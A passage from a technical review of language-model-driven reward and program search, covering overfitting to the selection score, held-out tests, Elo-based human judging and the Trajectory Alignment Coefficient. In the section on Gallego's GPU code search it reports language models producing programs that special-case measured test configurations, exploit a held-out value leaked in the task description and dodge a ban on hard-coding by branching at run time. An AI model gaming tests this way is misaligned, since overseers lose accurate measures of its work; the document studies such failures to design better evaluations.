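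| Whole tasks | Running a search method on tasks its developers never used | A search method tuned to a few tasks | Faults in any particular reward |
| The metric | Measuring contact force after a search that ranked by success | The gap between score and intent | Dangers that the new metric ignores too |

Testing on new episodes requires no further training, but it checks only the policy. If a reward's single training run went unusually well, the resulting policy may do well on every new episode, and only retraining with the same reward will show that the next policy is worse.

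A new environment can test either the policy or the reward. Ma and colleagues tested policies when they ran DrEureka's on a real robot. A policy may fail in a new environment because its training didn't include those conditions, even if the reward was good. Someone who wants to reuse the reward should train new policies with it in the new environment.

### Retraining the winner somewhere new

Hazra and colleagues ran a test of this kind on REvolve's driving reward. The search had used one environment in AirSim, a driving simulator. They then used its best reward to train policies from scratch in two other AirSim environments. One had lanes and a completely different landscape, with similar traffic. The other had more cars, which were actively manoeuvring. For comparison, they trained policies with the experts' reward and with the best reward from a version of Eureka that used human judgements,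 as REvolve did.

| Driver | Steps driven in the new landscape (of 1,500) | Steps driven in heavy traffic (of 1,000) | Fitness in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve's reward | 1,146 | 135 | 0.68 |
| Eureka's reward | 759 | 99 | 0.57 |
| Experts' reward | 710 | 71 | 0.48 |
| Human driver | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |

REvolve's reward kept its lead in both places. This is weak evidence that it had not overfitted to the original road, because it comes from one reward per method and two random seeds, and the number of steps varied a lot (the standard deviation for REvolve in the new landscape was 297). The experts' reward may also have been overfitted, since its weights came from a grid search, so its performance could have dropped for the same reason that a searched reward's would.

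The last two columns show a problem with the score. In heavy traffic, REvolve's fitness was 91% of the human driver's, although its policy lasted for only 13.5% of the episode. The fitness alone would suggest that the car drove nearly as well as a person. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes misses oncoming cars. That would be a fault in the learner, not the reward, but either way the hand-written score hid the failure, and a simple second measure, the number of steps, revealed it.

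In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) changed the physical conditions instead of the map. Their system, LIMEN, searches over what the agent observes as well as over its reward. They retrained the winners for two robot tasks with five seeds under each new condition. A four-legged robot that had to keep its balance when pushed succeeded 50.3% of the time under the original conditions, 17.8% when the pushes were twice as hard, and 10.3% when they came more often. A robot arm's success rate at following a moving target fell from 53.9% to 45.1% when the target moved 1.5 times as fast, and to 29.9% when the target's path was larger.

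Performance did not collapse completely, which Jaswal and colleagues plausibly take as a sign that the search captured something useful about the tasks. But a robot pushed twice as hard will fall more often under any reward. They did not retrain a reference reward under the same changes, so their results don't show how much of the decline came from overfitting and how much from the harder task.

### Choosing a search method is also a selection

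Luck can inflate the score of a winning search method, just as it can inflate the score of a winning reward. ERA-U, for example, was the last of 24 versions that its researchers compared on four Meta-World tasks, and it beat its starting point, RDA, by 0.21 on those tasks.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists all 24 versions, so that lead can be checked unusually well. The researchers used the four Meta-World tasks that published methods had not already solved, and ran most versions with three to five seeds. The last version's lead had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32, and they stopped there.

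Some of that 0.21 lead is probably luck. The intervals for the individual versions suggest a standard error of about 0.055. If all 24 versions were as good as RDA and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would still lead by about 0.11 on average, since the expected maximum of 24 standard normal draws is 1.95. Stopping the search as soon as a version scores very well also makes the last score more likely to be a lucky one.

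The proper test is on tasks not used in development. The researchers ranked all the methods on 21 tasks, then without the four development tasks, and then without all seven tasks they listed as used at any point in development. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second each time. ERA-S differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's success flag or reference reward instead of a vision-language model's rating. ERA-S had no tuning of its own, so its first place is especially encouraging.

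Removing seven tasks leaves 14 held out, but six of these are of little use for comparing the methods. Published methods had already mastered five, all from Meta-World, and every method reached the maximum on the sixth, balancing a pole. Two more, Hopper and Reacher, were part of the study of thirty design choices, and ERA-U includes the choice that helped most clearly there. If that result influenced ERA-U, only the six tasks from Assistax and HumanoidBench were both difficult and fully held out.

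Success on new tasks also doesn't measure the gap between score and intent. The recipe carried over to those two benchmarks, but the problem with the scores remained. The human raters found that none of the methods, including ERA-U and ERA-S, were consistently successful and natural.

### Sixteen wins that failed a held-out test

Gallego's search over GPU code, described earlier, is the closest controlled measurement of what such a test catches. It covered ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, using three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). Each run was a (1+1) loop of 10 to 15 rounds, with one current program and one revision per round. The held-out test then used a new configuration, such as a different grid size.

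Of 65 completed runs, 53 made the program at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 runs (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the new configuration, where the program either ran less than 5% faster or gave wrong answers. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be roughly 20% to 44%.

Gallego sorted the failures into four modes, using a language model for the first round of grading. A second model, without access to the first grades, gave the same grade in 15 of 21 cases.

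- Nine winners were tuned to the measured configurations. A simulation of a magnet had special code for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide. On a grid 1,536 cells wide, it ran at 0.88 times the speed of the original program.
- Two winners gave wrong answers on the new configuration. One ran 36.5 times as fast as the original where the search had measured it, but contained a wrong constant in a branch that the search never ran.
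- Three winners used a strategy that suited the measured conditions. One added points into buckets 6.87 times as fast when the data were spread evenly, but only 1.02 times as fast when a few buckets received most of the points.
- Four winners had a special branch for the held-out configuration itself, because the task description had given it away. They passed the test, so they are not among the 16.

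The other two failures were the harmless ones mentioned earlier, where the hardware left no room for a speedup. The 30% therefore includes two failures that involved no overfitting and excludes four programs that passed because they had access to the test in advance.

In a separate experiment on the leak, Gallego reran the three tasks with leaky descriptions with each model, once with the original description and once with every mention of the held-out configuration removed. With the original description, four of nine winners had a branch for that configuration. All four branches disappeared after the removal. One other winner covered the hidden value even though the description didn't mention it, because the value was a standard hash width that the model could guess.

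The effect on the held-out results is much less clear. Seven of nine winners passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. Gallego highlights one task where GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the leak and 0.68 times without it. But on the same task, the other two models failed with the leak and passed without it. Each combination had only one run, so these differences could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that models will use a leaked test, but weak evidence of how much this inflates the results.

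Which shortcut a search finds also depends on luck. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one that had produced a program that failed the held-out test produced another that failed at almost the same speed, but through a different shortcut. Another search no longer improved on its starting program.

Several of Gallego's design rules follow from these cases. Forbidding a shortcut in the prompt may only change its form. One task description banned hard-coding configuration values, so the winner read the value at run time and branched on it. Checking that the output is valid isn't enough, because eight of the nine programs tuned to the measured configurations gave correct answers on the new one but ran slower than the original. The equivalent mistake in reward search would be to accept a reward because its code runs without errors in a new environment. A useful test has to measure F there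 and compare it with F under the reference reward.

### How large a reused test has to be

A search reuses the same measured configurations many times. Gallego calculates how many configurations it would need for its score to be trustworthy without a held-out test. The mathematics is standard in research on reusing held-out data, and Gallego credits several earlier papers, including *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which is about reliable leaderboards.

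Suppose someone draws $N$ configurations at random from all those that matter, and a program's score on each lies within a range of width $B$. Each round of the search reveals one bit, whether the revision beat the current program. Once the language model's random choices are fixed, each proposal depends only on the bits so far. With $k$ bits in total, at most $2^{k+1}$ different programs could appear, and the list of possible programs is fixed before anyone draws the configurations.

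Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the chance that any one program on the list scores more than $r$ above its true average. That chance is at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. Multiplying by the length of the list and setting the total chance of error to $\beta$ gives

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For ten rounds at 95% confidence, $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With the three configurations that Gallego's loop used, $r$ is 1.33 times the range, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing $r$ to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. A single program tested once on fresh configurations would need only about 150, because the test is not reused.

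That calculation assumes one bit per round, but the real loop reported a speed for each configuration. If each speed counts as a 64-bit number, ten rounds reveal 1,920 bits, and the requirement rises to about 67,000 configurations. This is a worst case, since a language model can't exploit every digit. The bound limits how wrong a score could be, whatever the proposer does, but doesn't predict how wrong it will be.

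Gallego also proves that a few comparisons can substantially inflate a test score when a program can recognise which test case it is running on. Suppose the test cases fall into 12 equally likely groups. In a test set of 48 cases, some groups will appear more often than others by chance. A searcher can split the groups into six pairs and, for each pair, submit a program that does well on one group and badly on the other. A single comparison then shows which of the two is more common in the test set. After six comparisons, the searcher builds a program that does well on the more common group in each pair. Its true average hasn't changed, because the groups are equally common outside the test set, but in Gallego's simulation its measured score was 14 points too high on a scale of 100.

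The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many evaluation episodes a reward search needs. If a search runs five rounds of 16 candidates, and only the identity of each round's winner affects the next round, there are $16 + 16^2 + 16^3 + 16^4 + 16^5$, or about 1.1 million, possible candidates. If every policy faces the same evaluation episodes, about 850 episodes are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no policy's success rate is overestimated by more than 0.1. Real searches also show the language model the scores, which makes more candidates possible and would increase the number of episodes needed.

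Drawing fresh episodes for each policy is better. Each policy is then complete before its test exists, so the guarantee has to cover only the 80 policies that the search actually trained. If each policy is evaluated once, about 370 episodes per policy give the same guarantee, however much feedback the language model receives. Taking the best of ten checkpoints raises the number to about 480. A simulator that runs thousands of copies at once can supply that many episodes for a small fraction of the compute used in training, so luck in the evaluation episodes is fairly easy to deal with.

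The guarantee covers the trained policies, not the rewards. To get a similar guarantee for a reward across environments, a designer would have to treat each environment as one test case and train a policy in each one for every candidate reward. Most reward searches use one environment, which is too few for the formula to guarantee anything, and training in hundreds would take too much compute. A held-out environment can't provide a tight guarantee either, but it can reveal a reward that works on only one road.

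### Can a reward take the same shortcuts?

A graphics program can read the size of its grid and branch on it, whereas a reward function affects F only through training. Retraining in a new environment discards the old policy's learned behavior and keeps only the assumptions built into the reward. Branches for particular test cases are therefore less likely to help in reward code than in graphics code, and they are probably rarer.

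The bucket program is a closer parallel. Its strategy suited the data it was measured on, without any special branch. A reward's constants can suit its training environment in the same way. If a term falls off with distance at a rate that works well for a small table, the reward could win the search and then give almost no signal on a large one. Eureka's prompt includes the environment's source code, so a language model can also copy a number such as the table's height into the reward. A reviewer might notice a copied height, but would have trouble seeing that a rate of decay suits only one table.

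The comparison with graphics code is more direct for someone who keeps the trained policy. A policy observes its surroundings, so if every evaluation starts from the same few positions, training can fit the policy to those positions whatever the reward is.

A second environment from a well-known public benchmark suite may be new to the search but already covered in the language model's training data. Hazra and colleagues gave the variables in their prompts unusual names and avoided mentioning the simulator, to keep GPT-4 from reproducing existing code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists possible leakage of this kind among its limitations.

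Gallego advises holding out something that the prompt doesn't mention and that a model can't guess from a short public list. The magnet simulation failed its test only because its special code covered sizes that were powers of two, and the test size, 1,536, is not one. For a robot, an odd table height or an unusual level of friction is probably a better test than the next standard map.

The 30% failure rate should not be used as an estimate for reward search, because it comes from one chip, one run per combination of task and model, and a kind of program that can identify its test conditions directly.

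### A search whose test scores held up

Heavy selection doesn't always produce this kind of failure. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) searched for programs that solve three classic puzzles: packing items into bins, finding a short route through a set of cities, and fitting blocks onto a grid. Their method, EvoTune, generates up to 22,400 programs per run and retrains the language model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Because the score shapes the model's weights as well as the choice of programs, EvoTune applies more selection pressure than any reward search described so far.

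They measured the optimality gap, which is how far a solution falls short of the best possible one, so lower is better. The search used a validation set of puzzles, and the test set contained new puzzles from the same distribution. These are the average gaps of the top 50 programs over ten runs with a small Llama model.

| Puzzle | Validation, after 9,600 programs | Validation, after 22,400 | Test, after 9,600 | Test, after 22,400 |
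|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 4.96 | 3.73 | 4.39 | 3.21 |
| Shortest route | 2.580 | 2.554 | 2.582 | 2.566 |
| Fitting blocks | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.149 | 0.126 |

The gap for bin packing is smaller on the test set, but that may only mean the test puzzles were easier. A better check is whether the later part of the search helped on both sets. As the search went from 9,600 to 22,400 programs, the improvement on the test set was about 60% to 110% of the improvement on the validation set, across the three puzzles and three language models. On a third set, made by modifying the validation puzzles, it was 50% to 110%. EvoTune also beat its baseline, a search without retraining, on every puzzle with every model, on all three sets.

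Surina and colleagues scored every stored program on each set. If the top 50 on the test set were chosen by their test scores rather than their validation scores, selection could also inflate the test results. Choosing the winners on the validation set before scoring any program on the test set avoids this problem.

Even so, the contrast with Gallego's results makes sense, because EvoTune's test puzzles came from the same distribution as its search puzzles, while Gallego's held-out configurations often differed in kind, with a different prime number or a different spread of data. If a reward search uses plenty of evaluation episodes, new episodes from the same simulator will probably confirm the winner's score. Testing the winner in a changed environment or with a different metric is more likely to reveal a problem with it.

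### What reward-search papers hold out

Google Cloud recommends held-out validation for AlphaEvolve to guard against programs that exploit the evaluator. This can catch a program that has memorised leaked test data, but it can't catch a mistake in the evaluator itself if the same evaluator scores the new data. In the transaction-scheduling task described earlier, the scoring program would have overscored an incomplete schedule of new transactions just as much, and only a different or corrected measure would have exposed the error.

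Reporting several measures can reveal a problem even when the search used all of them. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards that teach a robot to cross a crowd. To save compute, it first compares candidate rewards on recorded trajectories, then briefly trains small policies, and trains full policies only in the last three rounds. A language model ranks the finalists using the success rate, travel time, path length, distance from people, and share of time the robot spends in people's predicted paths.

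With people moving unpredictably, EvoNav's policy reached its goal 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a policy trained with a hand-written reward. It also collided in fewer episodes, 4.5% against 7.9%. But it spent 7.7% of the time in people's predicted paths, against 4.2% for the hand-written reward. When people moved more predictably, the figures were 8.9% and 3.1%. The success and collision rates alone don't show that EvoNav's robot spent roughly two to three times as much of its time in people's way. The language model had this number when it ranked the finalists, so the search selected the policy even though the problem was visible in the data.

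A metric is no longer held out once someone acts on its results. If a designer rejects the winning reward code because the policy trained with it presses too hard on a patient's arm, and then runs the search again, contact force has become part of the selection. Rejecting the winner may well be right, but the designer then needs another measure for the final test. It is simplest to choose that measure before the search and look at it only once.

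Retraining with fresh seeds also matters. Jaswal and colleagues retrained LIMEN's winners with ten fresh seeds to remove what they call post-selection bias. On the two robot tasks, where the retest used the same training length as the search, success fell from 67% to 45% for the arm and from 55% to 48% for the four-legged robot.

The table compares the tests behind the main results of five papers. REvolve comes closest to using every kind of check, but it uses only two random seeds.

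| Paper | Metric selected on | Metric reported | Fresh training seeds | Unseen environments | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (Eureka) | Benchmark's fitness score | The same score | Five new runs per final reward | No | No |
| Hazra and colleagues (REvolve) | Human preferences, or a hand-written score in the automatic version | Hand-written score and human preferences | Yes, in the new environments | Two, for driving only | Yes, by people who took no part in the search |
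| Jaswal and colleagues (LIMEN) | Success rate over three seeds | Success rate | Ten | Changed conditions for two robot tasks | No |
| Zhao and colleagues (EvoNav) | A language model's ranking from five measures | Those five, plus collisions and timeouts | Not stated | No, the same simulator with more and less predictable people | No |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (ERA-S and ERA-U) | Success flag or reference reward for ERA-S, a model's rating for ERA-U | Benchmark score, which matches ERA-S's selection metric only on Meta-World | Five or ten whole searches per task | Tasks not used to develop the method | Yes, by two of the authors |

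## Using human judges to select and to evaluate

People can judge policies during or after a reward search. During the search, they can choose which rewards to keep, replacing the fitness score F. Afterward, they can check the winner, as the raters in the BIRD study did. The same people could do either job by watching the same kind of video, but a verdict used to select a reward means something different from one used to evaluate the winner.

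If raters' verdicts decide which rewards survive, their impressions become the target. This can narrow the gap between score and intent, because people notice a humanoid flailing its arms even if nobody thought to write a rule against it. But the search could also favor a policy that only looks right from the camera's angle. A check after the search is independent only if its raters took no part in the search and nobody uses their verdicts to pick or revise a reward.

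### How REvolve turns votes into a fitness score

REvolve, the search by Hazra and colleagues, used people for both selection and evaluation on its driving, running and door-opening tasks. Each generation went as follows.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, and a learning algorithm trains one policy under each.
2. Evaluators watch pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, that show two different policies. They choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work.
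3. An Elo rating system converts the votes into a number for each policy, which serves as F.
4. Each new reward belongs to one of 13 "islands", or separate sub-populations. The search keeps the reward if its rating is at least the island's average.
5. To write the next generation, the search picks an island, favouring those with high average ratings, and then picks parents within it in the same way. Half the time, GPT-4 changes one component of a single parent. Otherwise it combines the best components of two parents. The prompt includes the evaluators' ticked comments, written out as text.

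Rewards occasionally move between islands. The islands keep weaker rewards, which Eureka would discard, because ideas in them might be useful later. After seven generations, REvolve returns the policy with the highest rating.

Every policy starts with a rating of 1,500. When policy A meets policy B, the system first calculates the score it expects A to get from their ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, and then corrects A's rating by the surprise:

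$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}, \qquad r_A \leftarrow r_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses. When two new policies are compared and one wins, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. A policy gains more points for beating a much higher-rated one.

Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, for 200 comparisons per generation and 1,400 over the whole search. Each comparison involves two policies, so each of the 112 policies took part in 25 comparisons on average. There are 6,216 possible pairs, so the evaluators saw at most 23% of them. The Elo system predicts the results of the other pairs from a single rating per policy, on the assumption that these ratings are enough to predict which policy would win.

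The winner's curse affects human votes just as it affects a success rate, because a rating based on 25 comparisons is noisy. Suppose all the policies are equally good, so every vote is a coin flip. Each vote moves a rating about 16 points up or down at random, while the formula pulls the rating back by about 4.6% of its distance from 1,500. After 25 votes, the ratings would have a standard deviation of about 50 points. The highest of 112 such ratings would be about 130 points above the average, as if that policy could win two comparisons in three.

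### What new raters preferred

Hazra and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting a new group of evaluators for the final comparison. They watched the best policies from each method, paired against one another, and all ratings restarted at 1,500. The comparison included a version of Eureka that used human votes and comments, and "Auto" versions of both searches that used a hand-written F and automatic feedback.

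| Policy | Driving | Running humanoid | Door-opening hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | | |
| REvolve, human judges | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, human judges | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Experts' reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

The first Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected win rate, given here in parentheses. REvolve leads the human-judged Eureka by 76 points in driving (61%), 29 points for the humanoid (54%) and 72 points for the hand (60%). It leads the experts' reward by 178 or 179 points on every task (about 74%). The human driver leads REvolve by only 11 points (52%).

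These win rates are approximate, because an Elo gap depends on the number of comparisons behind it. Suppose one policy would beat another 74% of the time in the long run. If both start with equal ratings, the expected gap is about 64 points after five comparisons and 104 after ten, approaching 182 only after many more. A small gap can therefore mean that the policies are similar or that few people compared them. The published ratings also have no error bars, so a lead of 11 or 29 points might be due to chance.

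The most consistent result is that both searches did better with human judgement on all three tasks. The human-judged REvolve should win 57% to 60% of comparisons against REvolve Auto, and the human-judged Eureka should win 61% to 67% against Eureka Auto. Some of this advantage is expected, because one group of people chose the policies and another group with similar tastes graded them.

It is more surprising that the human-judged searches also scored higher on the hand-written F, which their evaluators had not used. REvolve Auto selected its rewards by that very score and still finished behind. (Hazra and colleagues plotted the best-performing policy of each generation. If they picked it by the hand-written score, this was not a fully held-out test.)

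The evaluators' comments are a likely reason for REvolve's results. By ticking boxes, evaluators can show GPT-4 what was wrong with the way the humanoid ran, which the hand-written score F can't do. The driving score includes speed, closeness to the path and collisions, but not smoothness, although smooth driving was part of the prompt. REvolve changed the votes and the comments together, so its results, which come from only two seeds, don't show how much each contributed.

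### Written corrections to a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues tested human comments without votes on the task of making a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward instead of 16. After training, a person described the resulting behaviour in everyday language and asked for a change. This text replaced the automatic summary of the training run.

The first policy moved in forward squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck, and the third hopped on one foot. In the fourth reward, GPT-4 had dropped its earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back before the fifth and final reward. Anyone watching the videos could have written the first three corrections, but the fourth required comparing the code of two rewards.

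Ma and colleagues then showed two videos in random order to 20 students who were not involved in the research. In one, the humanoid was trained with the corrected reward, and in the other, with the best reward from an ordinary Eureka search, which had used forward progress as F. Fifteen students preferred the corrected version, even though it was 26% slower (5.58 against 7.53 on the benchmark's speed measure). Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

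If people had no preference between the two videos, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the share who prefer the corrected humanoid is 51% to 91%. But all 20 people judged the same two videos, so asking another 200 would measure the preference between these two policies more precisely but wouldn't show whether written corrections would produce a better gait the next time.

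The raters were new and their verdicts were not fed back into the search, so this is an independent check. It suggests that forward speed differs from what people like to see. It is less clear whether the score also differs from the intent, because the task description asked for the fastest possible run and the automatic search did that better. Someone who wants to win a race should prefer the faster humanoid, but someone who wants a robot to run near people probably shouldn't. Raters need to know which purpose they are judging for, or each will choose their own.

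The rewards for the two humanoids also went through very different amounts of selection. The faster humanoid used the best of up to 400 candidates, chosen for speed. The corrected one used the last of five rewards, with no competing candidates, so its improvement over the squat jump came from what the person wrote.

### What raters miss on video

People judge some things badly from video, and selecting rewards by their votes can't correct problems they don't see. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared real raters with an idealised one. In its search, a language model writes six rewards per round for five rounds. A person picks the best and worst video of each round, and the model uses both choices to write the next six. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to find the best of the six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five. Choosing between the five round winners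 takes four more, so a search needs 49 comparisons.

The idealised rater always picked the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues then replaced it with volunteers on five tasks. Their baseline was a language model that wrote the same number of rewards with no feedback. On average, the idealised rater improved on the baseline by 27.4%, and the volunteers improved on it by 18.4%.

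Hovering a quadcopter accounts for much of both averages, because the improvement on that task was over 50% in each case. On the other four tasks, the idealised rater's average improvement was 21% and the volunteers' was 9%, with two tasks at only about 1%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the figure for any one task is uncertain. Yu and colleagues define a search's score as the highest that any of its rewards reached, so these numbers don't reflect any mistake a volunteer made in choosing the final winner.

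*The Role of Human-in-the-Loop Preferences in Reward Function Learning for Humanoid Tasks* follows one volunteer through a first round of judging six humanoids. The volunteer correctly identified the worst one, which was spinning, and then judged the rest by how fast they ran. Two seemed faster than the others, and the volunteer chose the one with a benchmark score of 4.520 over the one with 5.937. The volunteer could tell good runners from bad ones by eye, but not the best from the second best. When the simulator can measure what matters, as it can with speed, scoring with a formula is better than using a human judge.

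Video is unsuitable for judging some tasks. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random speed commands, because a viewer couldn't tell whether it was obeying them. Contact force is also invisible on video, which probably misled the BIRD raters on the care tasks.

Rare failures are an even bigger problem. Suppose a car crashes once in every ten minutes of driving. A 35-second clip has only a 6% chance of including a crash. If the car's reward is compared 25 times, with a new clip each time, the raters see about 15 minutes of driving and have a 77% chance of seeing at least one crash. For a car that crashes once in ten hours, that chance is about 2%. A simulator can count collisions over thousands of episodes, so a designer who lets people choose between policies should still count collisions automatically and reject any policy with too many.

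New raters correct for the luck and individual tastes of the first group, but if they watch the same kind of clip, they will miss the same flaws. A final human check therefore needs to be paired with measurements of quantities such as force and collisions. It can also use longer clips, another camera angle, or videos chosen because something unusual happened in them.

### What human judgement costs

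In REvolve, human evaluation took far less time than training. Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so seven generations took about 350 hours, or 5,600 processor-hours. Watching all 1,400 pairs of clips one after another would take 23 to 31 hours, and each evaluator's 20 pairs would take less than half an hour.

When training is fast, waiting for people to vote can take longer than the training itself. A full Eureka run took Ma and colleagues less than a day on eight graphics processors. If every round had to wait for ten people to vote, the search could easily take a week. The votes also apply only to the policies in the videos, so a second search needs new votes, whereas a hand-written F can be reused with almost no extra work.

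A final check needs far fewer votes than a search because it compares only a few policies. A calculation like the one for training seeds gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level: about 32 if people prefer one reward's policies 74% of the time, about 160 at 61%, and about 1,200 at 54%. These numbers assume independent comparisons, so the videos should show several policies trained under each reward with different seeds. With only one policy per reward, a preference could be due to the training run rather than the reward.

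When raters are limited, it usually makes sense to use them for the final check. Human votes inside the search are worth collecting when nobody can write down a usable F, or when watching a few early winners shows that F rewards the wrong thing. Written corrections take less human effort, since one person watching one video per round can supply them.

### Checking a reward's ranking before training

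All of these methods need a trained policy for people to watch. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025, uses human judgement earlier. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did and what happened, such as one whole episode. A person ranks a set of recorded trajectories, and the designer calculates the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the candidate reward function would have given to each one. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

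$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which Booth and colleagues used to compare learning setups.

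In the paper's example, a car can complete its trip, stay parked or crash, for total rewards of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option is a reckless driver who completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other. The average reward for reckless driving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank those two the other way round but agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Knox and colleagues' risk check tests for the same flaw, but the coefficient can detect other disagreements at the same time.

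The coefficient doesn't require a reference reward, and it stays the same when the reward changes in ways that preserve the ranking of trajectories. Doubling every reward doesn't affect it. Neither does the strict form of shaping described earlier, as long as the two trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

The choice of trajectories matters more than their number. The paper recommends a varied set, such as trajectories from agents partly trained with different rewards. In a small version of the hunger-and-thirst grid, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, and one person can manage to rank 12.

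The paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners each saw pairs of reward functions for the grid world and a "domain expert's" ranking of 12 trajectories, and chose the reward that better matched the expert's preferences. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. Their mental workload ratings, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the chart added.

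Better policies here are those that did better on average across three learning algorithms with various settings, so the choices were not tied to one learner. But the researchers produced the expert's ranking from the task's own evaluation metric instead of asking a person, and they graded the policies by the same metric. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but not how well the method works with a real expert who is inconsistent or overlooks something. The measured time also excluded the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

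In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test using a real person's preferences. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All eleven participants could see the total reward that their current weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

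Policies trained with the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient (standard error 18 percentage points) and 20% of the time in the group without it (standard error 20 points). The second group had five people, so apart from rounding, its figures are possible only if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. If a second person's reward in that group had always worked, the group's average would have doubled.

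Participants with the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it. They could make these changes in one sitting because no policy had to train between them. A reward search could also screen candidates without training a policy. Running 16 generated rewards on a dozen recorded episodes takes almost no compute, and any reward that scores a crash above a parked car could be discarded before training starts.

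A high coefficient is much weaker evidence for a reward than a low one is against it. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, and the coefficient weights them all equally. A reward that gets one pair wrong still scores 0.97, even if that pair is the crash and the parked car. The designer should therefore check which pairs the reward gets wrong as well as the coefficient.

Like the EPIC distance, the coefficient covers only the behaviour in its sample. Reinforcement learning searches for new behaviour that earns more reward, so people still need to watch the policy after training.

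Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training objective by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function that a learning algorithm can optimise. Reward models trained this way matched or beat those trained with the standard method on three simulated control tasks. But a designer who fits a reward to a person's comparisons, or selects one for its high coefficient, needs to test it on other comparisons that were set aside.

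## Replacing the success score with a model's judgement

A designer can hold out the benchmark score for the final test by ranking candidates some other way. Collecting human votes in every round can be slow, so several systems have a language model or vision-language model judge the trained policies, and use its judgement as the fitness score F.

Developers mostly built these systems to search where no benchmark score exists, or to catch behaviour that a success rate ignores. Being able to use the benchmark score as an independent test is a by-product, and the test is independent only if the score hasn't influenced the search in some other way.

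### How models rank trained policies

RDA, the starting point for ERA-U, has a vision-language model score each part of a task separately. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. GPT-5 splits the instruction into seven subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the package, and writes the candidate rewards. After training, RDA records three episodes of each policy. GPT-5 looks at frames from each episode and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. The candidate with the highest average score wins the round, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward.

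In one round, the humanoid leaned on the box and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask about hands 0.5, and its next reward gave credit for forward motion only while both hands touched the box.

Lee and colleagues graded the final policies by the benchmark's success rate and by an "alignment rate", for which a different model, GPT-4.1, used videos to rate how well each policy followed the instruction. They ran three searches per task.

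| Reward from | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark's developers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA gave up a little success for much better alignment. Eureka's humanoid often delivered the package by throwing it.

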